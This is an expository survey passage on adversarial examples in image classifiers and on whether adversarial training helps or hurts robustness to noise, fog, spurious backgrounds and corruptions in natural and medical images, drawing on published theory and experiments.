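If accidental and malicious errors came from the same flaw in a model, fixing it might protect against both, including changes outside any uncertainty set. Two papers from 2019 each proposed a possible shared cause. One traced adversarial examples to the errors that classifiers make in random noise, and the other traced them to patterns in the data that predict the label but that people cannot see.

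### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An attack succeeds if part of this error set lies within the attacker's allowed distance from the image. Random noise causes an error if it moves the image into the set. The two failures are linked if the share of noisy images that fall in the set determines how close the set is to the original image.

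For a flat boundary, it does. Suppose the boundary lies at Euclidean distance $d$ from a correctly classified image, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The error rate $\mu$ is the chance that this number exceeds $d$, so

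$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary at a distance of $2.33\sigma$.

The noise is much longer than that, because it also moves the image in every other direction. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about $388\sigma$, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy image. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, it is about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the nearest error would be further away than a typical noisy point, which may be why adversarial examples seem surprising.

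Lowering the error rate in noise moves the boundary away from the input only slowly. Doubling the distance to $4.65\sigma$ requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the nearest error they found was about as far away as the formula predicts. The formula fitted the adversarially trained network worst, because that network's errors were further away than predicted.

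The formula's prediction was roughly right for one photograph of a panda. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, which has a typical length of 31, made the network label the photograph "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error much closer, at 0.024.

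For noisy images, the formula gives an upper bound on the typical distance to an error, and the bound holds for every classifier. If a classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape brings errors closer. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to the limit. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already proved a similar result for artificial data on a high-dimensional sphere. The bound for noisy images does not apply to the clean photograph, because a classifier could be right everywhere near the photograph and wrong only further out, where the noise lands. For clean images, the link between errors under noise and vulnerability to attack is a pattern observed in trained networks, and it can have exceptions.

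Accuracy on clean test images is a much weaker guide. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a classifier that makes no errors on its data. The two classes fill the two halves of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1, separated by a flat boundary. The share of points further than $\Delta$ from the boundary is at most $(1-\Delta^2)^{n/2}$. With 3,072 dimensions and $\Delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 2%, so at least about 98% of the points are within 0.05 of the other class.

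### Training on noise and training on attacks

If the two kinds of error are linked, training against one should reduce the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with noise no larger per pixel than the attack gave almost no protection. Ford and colleagues later trained with noise whose standard deviation went up to 0.4, more than ten times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8/255. This moderately improved resistance to small attacks, though adversarial training improved it more.

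In the other direction, they tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on common corruptions, a benchmark of computer-made noise, blur, weather and compression effects. These are its accuracies in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity, beside those of a standard network and one trained on noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.1:

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Noise training |
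|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on noisy images, as the theory predicts, and also helped with some kinds of blur. But both adversarial training and training on noise substantially reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the standard one. The theory is about random noise and doesn't cover fog, but fog is closer than speckle noise to what most people mean by accidental shift.

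Handwritten digits are an exception even for noise. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues hardened resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but it was less accurate than a standard network in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ (78.2% against 96.9%) and in noise that blackens random pixels (27.5% against 81.4%). The hardened network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels small changes but does little against large ones, so the training made the network resistant to attack without fixing whatever makes networks fail in noise.

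Researchers can still use the link to test a proposed defence easily, by measuring its accuracy on noisy images. Ford and colleagues tried this on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, such as compressing or randomly resizing the image. None improved accuracy in noise, so a noise test would have exposed them before anyone built a stronger attack. But the test can also reject a defence that resists attacks within its threat model, as the MNIST network shows.

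Accidental changes can also be almost invisible. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images scored 57% on very noisy photographs held uncompressed in memory, but 10% on the benchmark's published copies, which had been compressed as JPEGs. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The rival account concerns what models learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard training picks up any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if

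$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0,$$

meaning that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if an attacker can reverse that agreement within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

A made-up example shows how a feature can predict the label well and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and the same half of them, scattered at random, are on average 0.01 brighter than usual in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. The other half shift the opposite way. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody could see the pattern. But if we flip the sign of the second half's deviations from usual brightness and average over all the pixels, the result has a mean of $+0.01$ for cats and $-0.01$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Its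 sign gives the wrong animal about once in 3.5 million images. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.02 can reverse the sign almost every time.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ also makes the same feature wrong on about 3% of images, as one would expect from Ford and colleagues' argument. The two accounts are compatible because reliance on a faint pattern spread over many pixels produces both errors in noise and errors on images very close to clean ones.

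To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, to a person, every label looks random:

1. Train an ordinary network on normal data.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random, say "bird" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Alter the image imperceptibly until the network answers "bird".
4. Label the altered image "bird".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on normal, correctly labelled images.

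The second network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. It would have learned nothing useful if adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network. In a harder variant, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled a bird. A network that learned the visible features would then get normal test images wrong. Networks trained on this variant still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the smaller ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

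Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data by changing each image until it contained only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Standard training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack. This evidence is weaker, because when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. They found that the network had learned non-robust features again from the cleaned images.

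### Objections to the feature account

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published comments on the paper, some of which narrow its claim. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the comments helped refine their understanding.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features of the new class. Goh estimated that these traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy achieved with random labels. This objection applies less to the fixed-rule version, because its strong visible features point to the wrong class.

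Another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggests that the second network may be copying the first through its answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. If it is copying the first one's features instead, that is what they hypothesised. The test scores show that the copied features also work on unaltered images.

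*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that do not reflect any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, since they claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues measured how common such "bugs" are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts, and counted an attack on the original as exploiting a quirk of that one network if it hardly changed the copies' answers. By their loosest threshold, 64% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. This suggests that attacks mainly exploit features at the budgets most researchers study.

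Bugs and features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network against the worst small change to its weights rather than to its inputs. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it removed most bugs and raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, accuracy stayed below 1%, and an attacker could still manipulate the features with changes no larger than before.

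A more recent proposal is that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed in small artificial networks that more superposition makes attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduces superposition. For a real image network they had only indirect evidence of the second effect. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, because these raise the loss under attack and interfere heavily with other features. On this account, an accidental shift such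 as fog would cause errors in the same way only if it happened to activate many interfering features together, which there is no particular reason to expect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism.

### The exchange with Gilmer and Hendrycks

Justin Gilmer, a co-author of the paper on noise, and Dan Hendrycks wrote the Distill comment most relevant to accidental shift. Researchers on distribution shift already accepted that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial patterns in the old data, and Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are a special case of this. In their view, adversarial examples are what a worst-case search over possible shifts finds. As evidence, they cited networks trained and tested on ImageNet images filtered to keep only the finest detail. The images look plain grey to a person, but the networks labelled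 50% of them correctly.

They then argued from the fog and contrast results that adversarially trained models are not generally robust and merely favour different superficial patterns. (They reported the fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% as the result for fog, but in Ford and colleagues' results it is the figure for contrast. In the heaviest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%.) They wanted researchers to test models on many kinds of shift instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

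Ilyas and colleagues replied that the grey images fit their account well. They accepted that failures in noise could come from useful non-robust features, but said that most researchers had treated such failures as defects that better models would not have. Such defects should become rarer as accuracy improves, but a model that gains accuracy by using more non-robust features could become more fragile. Ilyas and colleagues also agreed that small perturbations are a very small part of what models should withstand, and expected that studying other changes would reveal more non-robust features.

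The reply does not address the point about fog, but both sides can be right. The fog result is evidence about what adversarial training does to a network, while the relabelling experiment is evidence about why attacks work.

### Non-robust features that mislead without an attacker

In the relabelling experiment, non-robust features help networks classify ordinary images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for ordinary images on which these features cause errors. They compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 5,002 photographs, and the reverse was true of 2,140, or 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the standard network's errors on these 2,140 images to non-robust features that point to the wrong label.

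To test this, they filtered out fine detail, and the standard network then labelled 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. The same filter reduced its accuracy to 85.1% on images that both networks had got right. When they transferred the detail to a different photograph, the network gave that photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail did not mislead on its own. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the group and added 873 others. Which images belonged to the group also depended heavily on the network's architecture.

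The evidence for the cause is only suggestive, because any two networks disagree about some images. The standard network was also already wrong on all 2,140, so no alteration could lower its score. Many of them may be borderline images that a small change can tip either way, which would also explain the turnover after cropping. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, the features that attackers exploit also cause some errors when there is no attacker and no shift. Discarding those features still has a drawback, because the standard network was more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 70.4%.

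### Why a shared cause need not have a shared cure

If accidental and malicious errors arise from the same features, evidence about one is also evidence about the other, and a model that stopped using those features would be safer from both. But robust optimisation lowers the loss on a chosen set of input changes, and training can achieve this without removing a shared cause, as it did in the MNIST network by rounding pixel values.

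Even when training removes the shared cause, the features the model uses instead may fail in other ways. Suppose that in the cat and dog example, the cat photographs also have an average brightness 0.1 above the midpoint, and the dog photographs 0.1 below it. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.02 cannot reverse this difference, and random noise averages out over 10,000 pixels. Adversarial training would therefore push a network away from the scattered pattern and towards overall brightness, which would protect it from both attacks and noise. But if overcast weather darkened every photograph by 0.2, the network would classify every cat as a dog. The scattered pattern would still distinguish them, because darkening all pixels equally does not change the difference between the marked and unmarked ones.

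Real networks may lose accuracy in fog for other reasons, but in the example, as in Ford and colleagues' experiment, results improve in noise and get worse when the light changes. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on medical scans. They likewise note that a feature that is fragile under attack need not be fragile under other shifts. Whether adversarial training helps with a particular accidental shift therefore depends on which features the shift damages and which ones the network still uses after training.

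## Theory and tests of when training against attacks weakens robustness to accidental shift

In the cat and dog example, adversarial training pushed a network towards relying on overall brightness, which the weather can reverse but an attacker cannot. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves that something similar happens in a linear model and tests for it in image classifiers. It divides a model's inputs into core features, which bear on the true label, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it in the training data. The shape of a duck's bill is a core feature of a waterbird, and the lake behind the duck is a spurious one. Accidental shift often breaks the link between a spurious feature and the label, for example when someone photographs the duck in a car park.

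### The loss of a linear model under attack

In their model, the quantity to predict is $Y = \langle X, \theta^* \rangle + W$, where the features $X$ are jointly Gaussian, $W$ is independent noise, and the true weights $\theta^*$ are zero for every spurious feature. Once the core features are known, the spurious ones add no information about $Y$. Standard training with unlimited data therefore gives the spurious features no weight, however strongly they correlate with $Y$.

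Now suppose that a model uses weights $\theta$, and an attacker can add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ to the features. The attacker can always push the prediction further from the truth, so the size of the error grows from $|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle|$ to

$$|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q.$$

The dual norm $\|\theta\|_q$ is the most a change of size 1 can move the prediction. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, whose limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $\theta$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, whose limit applies to each feature separately, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

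Let $s^2$ be the clean squared error, meaning the average squared error without an attack. The error is Gaussian with mean zero, so its average absolute size is $c_1 s$, where $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Squaring the expression above and averaging it gives Moayeri and colleagues' formula for the loss under attack:

$$c_2 s^2 + \big(c_1 s + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2.$$

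Adversarial training minimises this sum, so it will increase clean error if that reduces the norm enough. Whether this makes the model use spurious features depends on which norm is used.

Two features are enough to show this. Let both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, let the true weights be (1, 0), and let the noise have variance 0.01. The first feature is then core and the second spurious. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a model that uses only the core feature and one that uses both equally compare as follows:

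| Weights | Clean error | Loss under $\ell_2$ attack | Loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Clean error if the correlation vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.51 |

Under $\ell_2$ attack, the model that uses the spurious feature does better. Against the weights (1, 0), the attacker puts the whole budget into the first feature and moves the prediction by 0.5. Against (0.5, 0.5), the best attack changes each feature by 0.354 and moves the prediction by only 0.354. Using more features forces the attacker to spread the budget, and here the smaller change in the prediction outweighs the extra clean error.

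These two sets of weights are only illustrations. The weights that minimise loss under $\ell_2$ attack are about (0.69, 0.25), with a loss of 0.264, while the lowest loss for a model that uses only the core feature is 0.322. If the correlation vanishes, the clean error of the optimal weights rises more than fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.17, though this is a smaller rise than for (0.5, 0.5).

These results are consistent with the guarantees of DRO. For the weights (0.5, 0.5), the error without the correlation is 0.51, which is above the worst case of 0.323, so that shift must lie outside the uncertainty set. The model's resistance to attack also depended on the correlation. Without it, the model's loss under $\ell_2$ attack is 1.04, three times that of the core-only model.

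### Why the norm and the scale matter

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full budget. Moving weight from the core feature to the spurious one therefore leaves the sum of absolute weights and the attacker's power unchanged, but increases the clean error. In the two-feature example, the best weight on the spurious feature under $\ell_\infty$ attack is zero at every budget.

That changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale, because an attacker with the same budget can then change it less relative to its size. Suppose we multiply the second feature by 3. The weights (0.5, 0.167) now make the same predictions as (0.5, 0.5) did before, but they add up to 0.667 instead of 1. Their loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack is 0.301, below the core-only model's 0.340. With a correlation of 0.9, the optimal weights include the second feature once its scale exceeds about 1.1 times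 that of the first.

Moayeri and colleagues confirmed the pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features, measuring reliance as the spurious features' share of the squared weights. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attack, reliance grew with the budget. Under $\ell_\infty$ attack, it grew only when they scaled the spurious features up. The $\ell_1$ attacker, which has a fixed total to divide among the features, increases reliance most. The dual norm in this case is the largest single weight, which a model can lower only by evening the weights out. At large budgets, reliance levelled off at the spurious features' share of all features.

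These results assume unlimited data. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) studied finite samples and found a similar difference between the norms. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks behaves like the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and training against $\ell_2$ attacks behaves like ridge regression, which shrinks weights without dropping features. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the $\ell_\infty$ weights were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. The researchers also found that if a model has more weights than training examples, every budget up to some threshold gives the same solution, the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. Raising the budget within that range therefore does not change reliance.

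Deep networks show some sign of the lasso-like behaviour. Duan, Chen and colleagues found in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* that a few features dominate the predictions of networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Relying on a few features protects against accidental shift only if they are the core ones.

### Attackers who shift the whole distribution

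Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, replaced the separate limit on each input with a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and $p = 2$. For linear regression with Euclidean distance between inputs, the worst-case loss is

$$\big(s + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

The expanded formulas differ only in that the product of $s$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ no longer has the factor $c_1$. The loss is higher because an attacker with a shared budget can move inputs further when their errors are already large, which is where squared error rises fastest. In the two-feature example, (0.5, 0.5) still has a lower loss than (1, 0), but only slightly (0.358 versus 0.360). The optimal weights are about (0.71, 0.23), nearly the same as before.

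Mehrabi and colleagues' solution also shows where the weight on the spurious feature comes from. Unless they are all zero, the optimal weights have the form of a ridge regression,

$$\theta = (\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[YX],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ grows out of the attacker's budget. Ridge regression shrinks the weights most in directions where the data vary least. The true weights (1, 0) are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which responds to what the two features have in common, and (0.5, −0.5), which responds to the difference between them. Because the features are so correlated, the data vary 19 times as much in the first direction as in the second. The optimal solution keeps 95% of the first part but only 48% of the second, and adding these up gives (0.71, 0.23). So the model comes to depend on the spurious feature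 because telling the two features apart requires a direction in which a small change by the attacker does a lot of damage.

Mehrabi and colleagues studied a different trade-off, between a model's error on ordinary data and its error under attack. In linear regression, this trade-off widens as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. For two Gaussian classes with equal, uncorrelated variation in every feature, it disappears if those changes are measured by Euclidean distance, because the linear classifier that points along the difference between the class averages is best with and without an attack. But this classifier gives weight to any feature whose average differs between the classes, including a spurious one. The absence of this trade-off therefore doesn't show how the classifier will perform when a correlation breaks.

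They also studied two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. As the width grew from 250 to 1,000 units, both kinds of error fell, but the trade-off between them did not shrink.

### Tests on ImageNet models

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the linear model, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models released by other researchers. The models were ResNet18s and ResNet50s, two sizes of a common image network. For each size, there were models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at five budgets per attack type. A standard network of each size served as the baseline.

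Moayeri and colleagues first compared two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the common corruptions benchmark, damages the object and the background alike and leaves the link between them intact. ObjectNet contains photos that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and it shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Adversarially trained models are less accurate to begin with, so they divided each model's accuracy under shift by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was roughly the same for all models on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones.

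This fits the theory, but I would not put much weight on it alone. The ratio is a fair control only if accuracy under shift is proportional to ordinary accuracy. If weak models of every kind lose proportionally more on ObjectNet, adversarially trained models would have low ratios merely because they are weak, and checking this would require comparing many more models. The ImageNet-C result also covers only the noise, blur and digital corruptions. It omits the weather category, which includes fog, one of the two corruptions that most harmed Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

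The tests with swapped backgrounds are more direct. They use ImageNet-9, a dataset of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, with versions in which the objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced the dataset and found that classifiers use the background even when the object is in plain view, and that a suitably chosen background can fool them on 87.5% of images. Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy when the background came from another image of the same class with accuracy when the background was random. The difference, called the background gap, measures how much accuracy a model loses when the background no longer matches the object's class.

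A standard ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while a ResNet50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks at the largest budget lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models had a larger absolute gap than the standard network of the same size. Five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models did, about what one would expect if $\ell_\infty$ training had no consistent effect. The gaps grew almost steadily with the budget.

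Low accuracy is again a possible explanation. The ResNet50 with the 18.9% drop scored only 56.1% on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the standard one, and *Noise or Signal* reports that more accurate classifiers are more robust to changed backgrounds. But each $\ell_\infty$ model has roughly the same ImageNet accuracy as the $\ell_2$ model at the corresponding budget (the ResNet50 trained at the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget scored 54.5%). If low accuracy were the whole cause, the two groups should have had similar gaps.

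Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds, a dataset mostly used to test group DRO. Its images show landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. They retrained only the last layer of each network on Waterbirds, which kept the features from the original training. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy than the standard network when the background did not match the bird.

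They also measured reliance by adding noise to either the object or its surroundings and comparing how much each reduced accuracy. $\ell_2$ training made networks less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, on both datasets. $\ell_\infty$ training did so on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. They argue that with a thousand similar classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background indicate the wrong class, so background features have a smaller scale. This is consistent with the theory, but they offered it after seeing the result and did not measure the scale.

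In a final experiment, they tested whether a spurious feature can make a model harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and gave the networks standard training. When the test images kept the same link between tint and class, networks trained with a stronger link were more accurate under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget, so an attacker with the usual budget could not remove it.

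Moayeri and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features, but it counts only against a broad version of that view. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to features that a tiny change can reverse, and the tint is not such a feature. A network can give up fragile features and rely more on robust spurious ones in the same training run.

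### When adversarial training reduces reliance on spurious features

When Moayeri and colleagues extended their tests to a wider ResNet50, $\ell_\infty$ training sometimes seemed to make the network less reliant on backgrounds than standard training did. Their linear model does not explain this result. In that model, standard training already gives spurious features no weight, so $\ell_\infty$ training can match that but cannot reduce reliance further.

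Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, model a task with a core feature, a spurious feature and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is Gaussian with mean $\mu_1$ for one label and $-\mu_1$ for the other. The spurious feature has means of $\pm\mu_2$, and its sign agrees with the label with probability $\zeta$. Because the two clusters of core values overlap, the core feature alone cannot determine every label, so even the best classifier for the training data gives the spurious feature some weight that could be reduced. This is closer to how standard image networks treat backgrounds.

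The result depends on the bias $\zeta$ and on how clearly each feature indicates the label. Wang and colleagues measure this clarity by separability, which for a single feature is the squared ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. They write $m_1$ for the core feature's separability and $m_2$ for the spurious feature's.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

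1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Attack that classifier once, with a single gradient step on each training input.
3. Train a second classifier from scratch on the altered data, and test it on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

They found that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test data when the bias is moderate, over a broad range of separabilities, and when the bias is severe but the core feature is easier to separate. When the bias is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations can reduce accuracy. $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy in any setting.

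The averages of the two features show roughly why. Let both standard deviations be 1, as in their calculations, and let $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.7$. Among positive examples, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious one averages $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with their budget of 0.01 lowers both averages by 0.01, which removes 1% of the core signal but 2.5% of the spurious signal. The spurious feature is therefore relatively less useful to the second classifier, which relies on it less.

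If instead $\zeta = 0.95$ and $\mu_2 = 2$, the spurious feature averages 1.8 and loses only 0.6%, so reliance on it grows. Moayeri and colleagues found the same condition on scale, except that here the scale also depends on the strength of the correlation. An $\ell_2$ attacker changes each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it. That classifier already discounts the spurious feature because it is unreliable, so the attack removes a larger share of the core signal and the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

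The proxy simplifies a great deal. For a linear classifier, the attack moves every positive example by the same amount in the same direction, and every negative example the opposite way, so the second classifier is trained on the original data with the two classes slightly closer together. The attacker never responds to the second classifier. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial training that recomputes the attack at every step, but they again used linear classifiers and two-dimensional artificial data.

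The effects are also very small at this budget. When $\zeta = 0.7$, accuracy on balanced data rises by about 0.03 percentage points. The theory predicts the direction of the change well but doesn't establish that the change would matter in practice. Nobody can yet use the theory to predict what will happen on a real dataset because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, separability is hard to measure there.

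### What linear Gaussian models leave out

Both linear models treat core and spurious features as separate inputs. This is reasonable for an object and its background, which occupy different pixels. But Moayeri and colleagues point out that an image's colour can be spurious even though it shares every pixel with the object. An attack on one feature is then also an attack on the other, so the argument about dividing a budget no longer applies directly.

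The models also describe the best possible weights instead of the ones that training finds. A network may learn easy features first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts it alone. When a simple spurious feature is also present, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn this rule is no longer enough. Standard training can therefore produce a network that relies on a spurious feature even where the best solution would not, and adversarial training could make such a network either more or less robust to accidental shift.

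Finally, independent Gaussian features describe photographs poorly, because photographs occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study data in which a few hidden factors determine many visible features. By the estimates they cite, handwritten digits have only about 14 such factors. If a small change in any factor changes the whole image a lot, an attacker who can change the image only by a fixed amount can barely alter the factors. They proved that, in that case, the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy also approaches the best possible accuracy under attack, so the trade-off between the two shrinks.

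The theorem concerns data with the same correlations as the training data. If the background is one of the hidden factors, the attacker can't change it any more easily than the others, and the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy will use it wherever it helps to predict the label. Such a classifier could be accurate and hard to attack but still misclassify the duck in the car park.

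## Experiments that train image models on attacks and test them on accidental shift

Theory doesn't settle how much adversarial training helps or harms a real network in fog or noise, so researchers measure it. They train the same kind of network on the same images with and without attacks, then test both versions on shifted images. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in accuracy comes from the adversarial training. Nearly all of these experiments use common corruptions, so they provide good evidence about images damaged by software but weaker evidence about images from a new scanner or camera.

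### Two recent results that disagree

Mouton and colleagues, who found useful non-robust features in medical scans, also ran this comparison on five sets of medical images. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a convolutional network from scratch on each set. For adversarial training they used TRADES, a method that keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty if an attack changes the network's answer:

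$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$, which they set to 5, is the weight of the penalty. The budget was 4/255. They then tested the networks on copies of the test images with added noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other damage. These are the results for two of the sets, in per cent, averaged over classes so that rare ones count equally:

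| Dataset | Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | Unaltered | 88.55 | 76.08 |
| | Corrupted | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Unaltered | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| | Corrupted | 27.72 | 60.90 |

The gains under corruption are large, partly because the standard networks performed so badly. OctMNIST has four classes, so guessing would score 25%. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many of a clinic's images are damaged. On these figures, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only if more than about 37% of the tissue slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, are as damaged as the benchmark's corrupted images.

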